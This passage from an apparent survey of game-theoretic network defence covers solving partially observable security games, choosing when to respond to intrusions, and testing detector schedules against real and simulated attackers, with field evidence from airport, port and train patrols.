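new b(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) Σₐ y(a | s) P(o, s′ | s, d, a),

where d is the placement, o is what the detector reports, and y(a | s) is the probability that the attacker chooses action a in state s. The defender then rescales the results to add up to 1. The awkward term is y. In the example it is the 30%, and the attacker chooses it, so the defender can't compute a belief without assuming something about the attacker's strategy.

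### Beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable stochastic game is a Markov game in which the players don't see the state. After each round, each player receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and both players' actions. Each player remembers their own actions and observations and can base each action on that whole history.

In the general case, both players have only partial information. The defender's best placement depends on where the intruder is likely to be, which depends on where the intruder expects the detectors to be. That in turn depends on what the intruder thinks the defender has seen, and so on indefinitely. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, name these nested beliefs as a main reason such games have found few applications.

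The players can avoid nested beliefs by planning over complete histories, but the number of plans then grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. With two possible placements and two possible reports (alert or silence), a five-round plan has to specify a placement for each of 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ (about two billion) plans. For ten rounds there are about 10³⁰⁸. Even with one player, some questions about these problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. By contrast, if both players see the state and the discount factor is fixed, value iteration approximates the solution in polynomial time.

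Zero-sum games in which neither player sees the state can still be solved approximately. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) gives a search algorithm that provably gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. That time can still be too long for a defender with a deadline, and researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026).

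Another option is to restrict what the players can hide from each other. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský study games in which each player can reconstruct the other's beliefs, and they closely approximate the values of games with hundreds of states. For intrusion detection, though, the most useful restriction is to assume that only the defender has incomplete information.

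### An attacker who sees everything

In a one-sided game, the attacker sees the state, every past placement and every alert. The only thing they don't know is the placement the defender is drawing now. This removes the nested beliefs, because the attacker can work out the defender's belief, and the defender doesn't need to model the belief of an attacker who knows the state.

Few real intruders are fully informed, but some have insider help or have broken into the monitoring system itself. Assuming a fully informed attacker is also safe in a zero-sum game. Such an attacker can do anything a less informed one can, so the defender's guarantee holds against both.

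The first practical algorithm for these games dates from 2017. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, build it on the shape of the value function, which gives the defender's expected loss for each starting belief. Any fixed defender strategy has one worst-case loss for each starting state, because the attacker knows the state and responds to it. The expected loss is the average of these losses, weighted by the belief. With two states, a graph of loss against belief is therefore a straight line for each strategy. The defender uses whichever strategy has the lowest line at the current belief, so the value function is the lower edge of all the lines, and it is concave. (The researchers maximise rewards, so their function is convex.)

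For example, suppose an intruder is on host A with probability b and otherwise on host B, and the defender can check one host before a theft worth 10. Checking A leaves an expected loss of 10(1 − b), and checking B leaves 10b. The value is the smaller of these losses, which is zero when the defender is certain where the intruder is and 5 when b is one half.

A computer can't calculate the value separately for infinitely many beliefs, so the algorithm keeps two bounds:

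- The upper bound on the loss comes from strategies it has already found. The defender could use any of them, so the true value is never above the lowest of their lines.
- The lower bound comes from beliefs at which it has found a loss that the defender can't avoid. Because the value function is concave, it never falls below the straight lines joining these points.

In the two-host example, checking a host at random gives an upper bound of 5 at every belief. A version of the game in which the defender sees the intruder gives a lower bound of 0. Solving the game at a belief of 0.3 gives the strategy of checking B, with a loss of 3, so both bounds become 3 at that belief. At a belief of 0.5 the bounds are still far apart, at 5 and 2.14, but that gap doesn't matter to a defender whose belief will never be 0.5.

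In a game with many steps, the algorithm decides which beliefs deserve attention by simulating play from the starting belief:

1. At the current belief, it solves the stage game by linear programming, once with each bound standing in for future losses.
2. It considers the beliefs that could follow, one for each placement and report, and moves to the one that contributes most to the remaining gap.
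3. It continues until the gaps ahead are small enough. The permitted gap grows with each step because the game discounts later losses.
4. It goes back through the beliefs it visited and updates both bounds at each one.

The algorithm repeats these steps until the bounds at the starting belief are close enough. Proving that it always stops takes extra care because the attacker's strategy affects the defender's belief, so an attacker could keep steering play to new beliefs just beside those already settled. Horák and colleagues tighten the permitted gaps so that each update settles a whole neighbourhood of beliefs. Only finitely many such neighbourhoods fit into the space, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

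The defender also needs protection against an attacker who doesn't follow the strategy assumed when updating the belief. The 2020 version therefore stores both the belief and the losses already guaranteed in each state, and the defender chooses only actions that keep to those guarantees.

### Sizes solved

Horák and colleagues tested the 2020 version on games with payoffs scaled to a range of 100, stopping when the bounds were within 1 of each other. The tests included search games, in which guards patrol two zones of a graph while an intruder tries to cross it unseen, and pursuit games, in which two pursuers hunt an evader on a grid.

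| Game | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit on a 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit on a 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | Unsolved after 10 hours (gap of 1.245) |
| Search with one guard in each zone | 964 | 640 seconds |
| Search with two guards in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 560 seconds |

The number of states alone is a poor predictor of how hard a game is to solve. The search game with 964 states took longer to solve than the one with 4,656, because a single guard in the first zone is harder to use well than two. In patrolling games with at most 856 states, the algorithm failed to solve 30% of the hardest cases within ten hours.

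These sizes are small for a computer network. A model that records which of 12 hosts an intruder controls already has 4,096 states. Slow intrusions are also difficult because they require a discount factor close to 1. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* shows that the original search isn't feasible with such discount factors and extends it to games without discounting.

### One probability per machine

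A defender can handle larger networks by keeping a less detailed belief about the intruder's position. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) models an intruder who spreads from machine to machine towards a target. The defender places one honeypot, a decoy that reveals the intruder and makes the connection where it is placed harder to use. An intruder who meets the honeypot can change route, and the defender can then move the honeypot.

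A full belief assigns a probability to every set of machines the intruder might control. With 17 machines, there are 32,769 such states. The compact version keeps only the probability that the intruder controls each machine, which is 17 numbers.

Separate probabilities for each machine don't show which machines are compromised together. If two machines each have a 50% chance of being compromised, the intruder may hold both or neither with equal probability, or always hold exactly one. The algorithm lets the attacker choose whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so its guarantee stays valid but may be too pessimistic.

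The compact strategy was hardly pessimistic in tests, coming within 1% of the best possible value on 100 random graphs of each size from 5 to 10 machines. The original algorithm ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine graphs, while the compact one handled 17 machines with less than 1 GB. No one could check the 1% figure at that size because there was no exact solution to compare with.

The model also leaves out false alarms. The honeypot reports an intruder if and only if the intruder uses that connection, so the defender knows that every alert is real but not how far the intruder had spread before it.

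### Choosing when to respond

Another way to keep the belief small is to track only whether there is an intruder, and not where. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, use three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and the end of the game. The belief is then a single number, the probability that an intrusion is in progress.

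The attacker decides when to start and end the intrusion. The defender has seven responses and must use them in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic. Each response causes a loss if there is no intrusion, as does every step of an undisturbed intrusion. The attacker again sees everything, including the alerts. Each player faces an optimal stopping problem, in which the only decision is whether to act now or wait.

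Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a threshold-based best response to any fixed attacker strategy. The defender acts when the belief reaches a threshold, which is higher when fewer responses remain. With the detector from the start of the section, a defender with a threshold of 10% would act on the first alert, and one with a threshold of 50% would act on the second.

When the defender has one response left and the attacker's timing doesn't depend on the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, the threshold follows from how two losses vary with that belief. The loss from acting now is linear in the belief, and the lowest achievable loss is concave and never exceeds it. The two losses can therefore be equal only on a single interval of beliefs, where acting now is optimal. This interval ends at 100%, because acting now is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion,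 and its lower end is the threshold.

The proof for several responses assumes that a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler found that their measurements satisfied this assumption almost perfectly. The assumption would fail if an intruder disabled some of the logging, because an unusually low count would then be suspicious too.

Thresholds make the game much easier to solve because they reduce a defender strategy to a list of seven numbers and an attacker strategy to a list of fourteen. In the T-FP algorithm, the players take turns finding good thresholds against a random mixture of all the thresholds their opponent has used so far. The algorithm finds these thresholds by trial and error, changing all the numbers slightly at once and moving them in the direction that helps.

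To get realistic alert counts, Hammar and Stadler built a copy of a company network from 31 virtual components. It ran the Snort intrusion detection software while simulated customers used the network and an attacker with 25 scans, password attacks and exploits targeted it. They recorded alerts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds each, or about eight days. Most counts fell between 0 and 1,000 whether or not an attack was under way, but very high counts came mainly from attacks.

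Training took about five hours on one graphics processor. By the end, neither player could gain much by switching to a best response, and the defender's thresholds performed almost as well on the emulated network as in simulation. Two simpler rules, acting on any alert and acting once Snort had dropped 100 packets, performed increasingly badly as the attacker learned to exploit them. The defender's position was weakest when it believed the probability of an intrusion was about 25%, because an intrusion was plausible but there was still little evidence to justify a disruptive response.

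The match between simulation and emulation is encouraging but limited evidence. The simulator's alert counts came from the same emulated network, and each check on that network used five attacks, compared with 500 in simulation. The attacker chose only when to start and stop, and picked commands at random in between. Most importantly, the model determines when to respond but not where to put detectors, so a defender would need to combine it with a placement method.

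Hammar continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025). *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) goes beyond a single yes-or-no belief. Aggregation groups similar beliefs, so the defender needs only one decision per group. Rollout then refines that decision during operation by simulating each available action from the current belief and following the grouped policy afterwards. This suits a network that changes often, because the defender doesn't have to re-solve the whole problem after every change.

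### Inspecting data flows

A defender who can't locate the intruder may still be able to follow the intruder's data. Dynamic information flow tracking attaches a tag to data from untrusted sources, such as an outside network connection. Anything a program computes from tagged data inherits the tag, and the system inspects tagged flows at selected points. The tag shows where the data came from even if no detector raised an alert along the way.

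Tracking and inspecting every flow would slow the machine too much, so the defender has to choose. Between 2018 and 2020, Shana Moothedath, Dinuka Sahabandu, Radha Poovendran and colleagues modelled this choice as a series of games. Each is played on a graph of processes, files and network connections, which the researchers build from system logs. The attacker steers a flow through several stages towards a target, and the defender chooses where to inspect. The games are general-sum because the slowdown from inspections counts only in the defender's payoff.

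In the earlier games, the attacker's best response is a shortest-path problem. The defender's best response is computationally hard to find, but a greedy method has a performance guarantee. For attacks with a single stage, a minimum cut gives an equilibrium, much as it does in the route games.

The later games add detection errors. An inspection may pass a malicious flow or flag a harmless one, and the players don't know the error rates in advance. The researchers give a learning algorithm that converges to a Nash equilibrium and test it on logs from a ransomware attack.

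Repeated inspection is valuable because detectors make errors. If each inspection catches a malicious flow 80% of the time and the errors are independent, three inspections on the same route catch 99.2%. Inspecting only tagged flows also reduces false alarms. With 100,000 harmless flows a day and a 2% false-alarm rate, inspecting every flow at one point produces 2,000 false alerts a day, but only 100 if 5% of the flows are tagged and the rest are skipped.

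Here the attacker doesn't know where the inspections will happen, and the defender doesn't know which tagged flows are malicious. Both know how far a flow has travelled, so the model doesn't have to include beliefs about its position.

### Inspections at random times

Kouam and Rass (March 2026) go further and give the defender no alerts between visits, as might happen if sensors stored readings for staff to collect later. The defender never updates its belief about the intruder's position and treats every machine except the targets as equally likely.

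What the defender controls is where to inspect and how often to return. Suppose visits come at an average rate of λ_D per hour and the attacker takes steps at an average rate of λ, both at random times. The next event is then an attacker's step with probability λ/(λ + λ_D), so the attacker completes at least n steps before the next visit with probability

[λ/(λ + λ_D)]ⁿ.

In the experiments, the attacker takes two steps for each visit. It reaches a target two steps away 44% of the time and one five steps away 13% of the time. Doubling the rate of visits would lower these rates to 25% and 3%, so frequent visits reduce the risk proportionally more when the attacker is farther from the target.

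A protected machine always stops an intruder who enters it. The attacker plans a route by solving a Markov decision process, with one of three levels of knowledge:

- An informed attacker sees the actual placement. (Kouam and Rass call this the Stackelberg case, although in most security games a Stackelberg attacker knows only the probabilities.)
- A blind attacker assumes that every placement is equally likely.
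- A partly informed attacker has some belief about the placement. The defender doesn't know this belief but knows the distribution it comes from, having shaped it with planted clues.

Kouam and Rass computed placements for attack graphs of a robotic arm (9 nodes), a warehouse robot (16 nodes) and Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application (33 nodes). They compared these placements with random placement and with protecting the shortest attack path.

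On the warehouse robot, all three levels of attacker knowledge led to the same placement, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. With five protected nodes, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender protected the shortest path. Unguard has several independent routes and no single bottleneck, so the best placement depended on what the attacker knew. Protecting five well-chosen nodes reduced the attacker's success rate to 9%, compared with 27.5% under the shortest-path rule. One of the most valuable nodes was a database that lay on two separate routes.

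These percentages come from the model, which assumes perfect sensors and no false alarms. They also depend on the assumption that the intruder is equally likely to be anywhere. Such an intruder is often already close to a target, which favours protecting nodes near the targets. A defender who knows that intruders enter through one public server might do better with a different placement.

### When the attacker knows more or less than the model assumes

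| Model | What the attacker knows | If the attacker knows less | If the attacker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided games, including optimal stopping | Everything except the defender's current draw | The guarantee holds | The guarantee fails if the attacker sees the draw |
| Information-flow tracking | The flow's position, but not where inspections happen | The defender may do better or worse | The attacker can avoid the inspections |
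| Kouam and Rass, informed attacker | The actual placement | The attacker's success rate can only fall | The placement holds no further secrets |
| Kouam and Rass, blind or partly informed attacker | Nothing, or a belief the defender has shaped | The attacker may take a different route | The attacker can avoid the protected machines |

If the defender assumes that the attacker sees everything, its guarantee holds however much the attacker actually knows, but it still depends on an accurate alert model. If the attacker can set off harmless alerts and the model omits that action, the defender's belief about the attacker's position will be wrong and the guarantee won't apply.

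In an example from Kouam and Rass, the attacker can reach the target by either of two short routes, each of which succeeds 80% of the time if unprotected, or by a long route that succeeds 35% of the time. The defender can protect one machine. An attacker who sees the placement takes an unprotected short route and succeeds 80% of the time, whichever machine the defender protects.

Now suppose planted clues convince the attacker that the first short route is slightly more likely to be guarded. The attacker takes the second, and a defender who guards that one stops every attack. (In the published calculation, the attacker takes the route they think is riskier, but swapping the two routes corrects this.) If the attacker sees through the clues, the success rate returns to 80%.

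Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, which weakens the defense considerably here. A defender who chooses between the two short routes by a secret coin toss holds the attacker to 40%, even if the attacker knows the method. Bluffing does better than the coin toss only if it works more than half the time.

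## Testing a strategy before relying on it

A mixed strategy that is optimal in a model can fail on a real network, and some of these failures are easy to check for in advance. The optimal strategy in the three-host game covers the database with probability 0.625 and the mail server with probability 0.375, which limits the expected loss to 3.75.

### The placement that actually ran

The attacker responds to the detectors that run, not to the strategy the defender computed. The defender should therefore work out each host's coverage from the logs and find the attack with the largest expected loss.

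Suppose the detector is down for updates a tenth of the time. Actual coverage is then 0.5625 and 0.3375, and an attack on the database causes an expected loss of 4.375. If the downtime is unavoidable, the defender can solve the game again with 0.9 of a detector. Coverage becomes 0.5875 and 0.3125, and the loss falls to 4.125. A short log isn't enough to detect a problem of this size, because over 30 days the share of days on the database typically differs from 0.625 by about 0.09 through chance alone. Over a year, the typical difference is about 0.025.

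People also change schedules. ARMOR, the scheduling software at Los Angeles airport, lets the police force or forbid a checkpoint. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, gives an example with three possible checkpoints, A, B and C. The software chooses A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. If an officer forbids C, the schedule is certain to be A and B. Frequent changes can undo the optimal strategy, so ARMOR warns users who forbid a likely combination or force an unlikely one.

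Interruptions have a similar effect. *Game Theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling* reports that in some real-world settings, even a small chance that a patrol can't follow its schedule has a dramatic impact.

### Comparing with simpler policies

The defender should next compare the strategy's worst-case loss with those of uniform randomisation and the best fixed placement. In the three-host game, those losses are 6.67 and 6. An exact minimax strategy can't do worse than either, so if it seems to, the program or the table contains a mistake. A heuristic strategy can do worse, so in that case the comparison tests the strategy itself.

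Uniform randomisation is often too easy to beat, as in the cloud network. Here, splitting the detector's time evenly between the database and the mail server already limits the loss to 5.

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with uniform randomisation by computing the attacker's best response to each. In one case with one checkpoint, the police's expected payoff (here, higher is better) was −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.112 with the uniform schedule. For dog patrols, three teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniform one, with payoffs of 1.37 and −1.47 on one Friday. These are results within the model, and they don't include the police's previous method, which was to repeat a fixed sequence of checkpoints.

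### Changing the numbers

Payoffs, detection rates and transition probabilities are estimates. To see which ones matter, the defender can change one estimate at a time and compare the old strategy's worst-case loss under the new value with that of a strategy recomputed for that value. The last row below uses the two-step attack, where the intruder chooses between Web and Jump.

| What is really true | Loss with the old strategy | Loss after solving again |
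|---|---|---|
| Database worth 12.5, not 10 | 4.69 | 4.05 |
| Mail server worth 7.5, not 6 | 4.69 | 4.29 |
| Test machine worth 3.75, not 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Detector catches 60% of attacks, not all | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| An undetected Jump reaches the inner network half the time, not always | 2.32 | 1.79 |

A large gap between the two columns means the estimate deserves more work. A 25% error in the database's value leaves the defender 0.64 units worse off, but the same error in the test machine's value does no harm. In the last row, the old strategy still guarantees 2.32 but wastes coverage on a step that is less dangerous than the defender thought.

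Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, describe such a test for ARMOR. They quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack. The strategy didn't change with one or three checkpoints, and changed only slightly with two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because coverage in these games depends largely on the attacker's payoffs, which the test didn't change. They also let attackers break ties at random or against the police instead of in the police's favour, which made little difference for the dog patrols. Pita and colleagues varied the share of one of two attacker types from 10% to 90%, and the strategy for two checkpoints stayed the same.

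### Predictable draws and missing attacks

A schedule with the right coverage can still fail if it is predictable. If the detector spends five days on the database, then three on the mail server, and repeats, the coverage is 0.625 and 0.375. An intruder who has noticed the cycle waits for a mail-server day and attacks the database, causing a loss of 10.

A defender can test a schedule by trying to predict each placement from the earlier ones. Someone who always guesses the database will be right 62.5% of the time, so anyone who reliably does better has found a pattern. The draws should come from a cryptographic random number generator. An ordinary generator started from the date can produce a schedule that looks random, but an intruder who guesses the starting value can reproduce it.

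People are poor judges of randomness, so an apparent pattern needs checking too. PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols, once went 60 days without starting a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and a user asked whether the program was broken. With one patrol a day and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 days, so it is normal for about two hours to be missing.

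Finally, the defender should add an attack that the model left out. Suppose nobody listed a backup server worth 8. It has no coverage, so an attack on it causes a loss of 8, more than twice the supposed limit of 3.75. Solving the game again with four hosts gives a value of 5.11, so no allocation of one detector can restore the old limit.

The hard part of testing a strategy is thinking of the attack. A red team, security staff who play the attacker, can find attacks that the modeller missed. Taylor and colleagues warn that at an airport such exercises are expensive, hard to repeat and potentially dangerous for the participants, and that a single exercise is probably unrepresentative. On a computer network, a red team is not at risk from armed guards and can repeat an attack many times.

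### Attackers who don't optimise

All of these checks assume an attacker who picks the best target. The most common alternative is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. If U(t) is the attacker's expected gain from target t, the probability of an attack there is

q(t) = e^(λU(t)) / Σₛ e^(λU(s)).

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. In the three-host game with the minimax coverage, an attacker with λ = 0.2 attacks the database 35% of the time, the mail server 35%, and the test machine 30%.

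Later models replace the expected gain with something closer to how people judge a target. Sinha and colleagues give the form

q(t) ∝ e^(w(t)c(t) + a(t)),

where c(t) is the coverage, a(t) is how attractive the target looks, and w(t) is a negative number for how strongly coverage puts the attacker off. The defender estimates w and a from past attacks. In this family, subjective utility quantal response lets attackers give coverage and payoffs their own weights instead of computing an expected value. Other models borrow from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people misjudge probabilities in systematic ways.

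Researchers have tested such models by paying volunteers to play the attacker. In the "pirates and treasure" game that Taylor and colleagues describe, players see what each target is worth and decide which one to raid. Some know exactly how often the pirates guard each target, and others know nothing about the guarding. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a large margin, although the paper doesn't give the number of players or the size of the margins. Strategies designed to exploit players' mistakes did even better against some players. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that combining prospect theory with subjective utility quantal response described players better still, but that players distorted probabilities differently than prospect theory predicts.

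How much the defender gains from these models depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the minimax guarantee also holds against attackers who make mistakes, and the defender may lose little by not exploiting those mistakes. Against the attacker with λ = 0.2, the minimax coverage gives an expected loss of 3.52. The best strategy against this attacker puts the detector on the database about 70% of the time and lowers the loss only to 3.47. But that strategy's expected loss rises to 4.2 if the attacker optimises, so a defender would have to be very sure of the model to use it.

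Attackers' mistakes matter more when the defender's strategy relies on steering attackers toward a particular target. The fraudster values the mail server at 10 and the database at 6. Coverage of 0.615 for the mail server and 0.385 for the database makes the mail server slightly more attractive to the fraudster, and the defender's average loss is 2.31 if the fraudster attacks it. But a fraudster who barely notices the difference and picks each host half the time causes an average loss of 4.23, which is worse than the 3.75 that the minimax coverage guarantees.

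### Robust strategies

One response is to assume less about the attacker. Monotone maximin, a method listed by Sinha and colleagues, assumes only that the attacker never chooses a less attractive target more often than a more attractive one, which covers quantal response and similar models. The defender then plans for the worst behaviour this allows. Against the fraudster, coverage of 0.59 for the database and 0.41 for the mail server limits the loss to 3.55 under that assumption. This is a modest improvement on 3.75, but it requires no estimate of λ. If the assumption is false and the intruder always attacks the database, the loss is 4.1.

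Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, likewise propose a robust alternative to planning against quantal response, then the leading approach in experiments.

Attackers may also dislike risk. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which chance affects the payoffs after both players have chosen, and each player gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Written for losses, the main example replaces the average with

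(1/θ) ln E[e^(θ × loss)],

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. If a break-in costs 2 or 10 with equal probability, the average is 6, but a defender with θ = 0.5 treats it as 8.65.

A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to randomise to hedge, so solving one linear program per target no longer works. Sinha proves that even approximating the best commitment is NP-hard. The faster of the paper's two methods runs local searches from several starting points, and its guarantee holds only if one of them reaches the global optimum.

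The paper's experiment is a good model for testing any strategy. It uses 1,592 elephant locations from a national park in Cameroon, grouped into ten targets for poachers. Sinha computed patrols from the earliest 70% of the data, then let a simulated poacher respond afresh to the remaining 30%. Planning for the poacher's risk aversion did essentially no harm compared with ignoring it, and it helped most when each patrol could cover only one target and the poacher was very risk-averse. When patrols could cover several targets, the gain was close to zero.

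### Learning while attackers change

A defender can also adjust the strategy as attacks come in. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (August 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits change arbitrarily from round to round. They measure regret, the gap between the defender's total payoff and that of the best single mixed strategy chosen with hindsight.

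Simply computing the best strategy against past attacks can fail badly, because an attacker can predict it. For example, if the defender always guards whichever of two equal hosts has had more attacks, an intruder who attacks the other one succeeds every time. Chen and colleagues add random noise to the record of past attackers before computing each new strategy. With T rounds, K attacker types, at most C attackers per round and at most F targets per attacker, the expected regret is then at most

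4CF √(K(F + 1)T).

The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and they prove that no method can improve on the √T in general.

On a network, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Payoffs in the model lie between −1 and 1 per attack. With one attacker per round, two attacker types and up to two targets, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 38,400 rounds, which is 105 years of daily draws or more than four years of hourly ones. Learning may be much faster in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

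A second algorithm needs only the total number of attacks on each target and also achieves regret of order √T. Most defenders don't know even this total, because undetected intrusions aren't counted. Both algorithms assume the payoffs are known, and the tests were simulations.

### Evidence from airports, harbours and trains

The longest record of these methods in use comes from physical security. ARMOR has scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport since August 2007 and dog patrols since that November. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops at its checkpoints in January 2009 that turned up firearms and led to five arrests. They call the data encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and the list includes no comparable month from before ARMOR.

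A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. Afterwards, they moved checkpoints during the day and, with a larger budget, ran more than one. Senior officers said the airport had become safer, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show ARMOR was responsible, since there was no controlled experiment.

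*IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) introduced a tool of the same name for transport networks. The tool has scheduled US air marshals since October 2009 and, according to Tambe and colleagues, handles thousands of flights a day. Its adoption shows that the air marshal service found the schedules workable, but not that they stop hijackers.

PROTECT has scheduled patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the old patterns in its patrols disappeared and that important sites received more patrols. A team acting as terrorists assessed the port before and after and judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, without using extra boats. But they had received better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the schedule alone.

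The clearest measurement comes from ticket inspections on Los Angeles trains. Inspectors often have to stop to deal with a passenger, and a fixed timetable is useless once they have missed a train. *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* models a patrol as a Markov decision process, so that inspectors have a next step wherever an interruption leaves them. In a 21-day trial, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues recorded 15.52 captures per 30 minutes with the game-theoretic schedule, 63% more than the 9.55 recorded with a schedule based on uniform randomisation.

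This trial counted real offenders under two policies, which the airport and harbour evaluations couldn't do. The count was possible because fare evasion is common and fairly harmless. But three weeks may be too short for passengers to learn the new pattern, and a passenger without a ticket plans much less than a terrorist or a patient intruder.

The number of captures is also a poor measure of deterrence, because it falls both when a schedule frightens offenders away and when offenders learn to avoid the patrols. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many attacks didn't happen because of the security. This is harder when attacks are rare. If an unprotected site suffers one attack every ten years on average, it still has a 61% chance of going five years without one. Switching the protection on and off would give better data, but Taylor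 and colleagues consider that impractical at best and unethical at worst. *Security Applications* (2009) adds that laboratory experiments are a poor substitute because they leave out features of the real problem.

### Tests on computer networks

Taylor and colleagues expected computer intrusion to be easier to study than terrorism. Attacks are far more frequent, companies hold data on them, and people can often tell afterwards which alerts were false and which attacks the detectors missed. A defender can also run several detection methods on the same live traffic and compare them, while an airport can try only one schedule at a time. Live comparison helps less with detector placements, because an intruder who faced a different placement might have taken a different route.

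Tests of these games on networks have mostly measured the games' inputs, such as error rates and slowdowns, or replayed old logs. Hammar and Stadler's emulation went further than the others, but it tested when to respond, not where to place detectors. No published study appears to have run a game-theoretic detector placement on a live network and compared the number of intrusions it caught with the number caught by another policy.

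*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) provides part of what such a study needs. It sets out a framework for scoring intrusion detection tools and procedures on a common scale, which could also be used to compare placements.

The larger obstacle is the small number of attacks. Suppose one policy catches 60% of intrusions and another 40%. An experiment needs about 95 attacks under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A network with one serious attack every hundred days would take 52 years to accumulate all 190. A red team could launch that many in a few weeks, provided its members choose their routes freely and have time to learn how often each detector runs.
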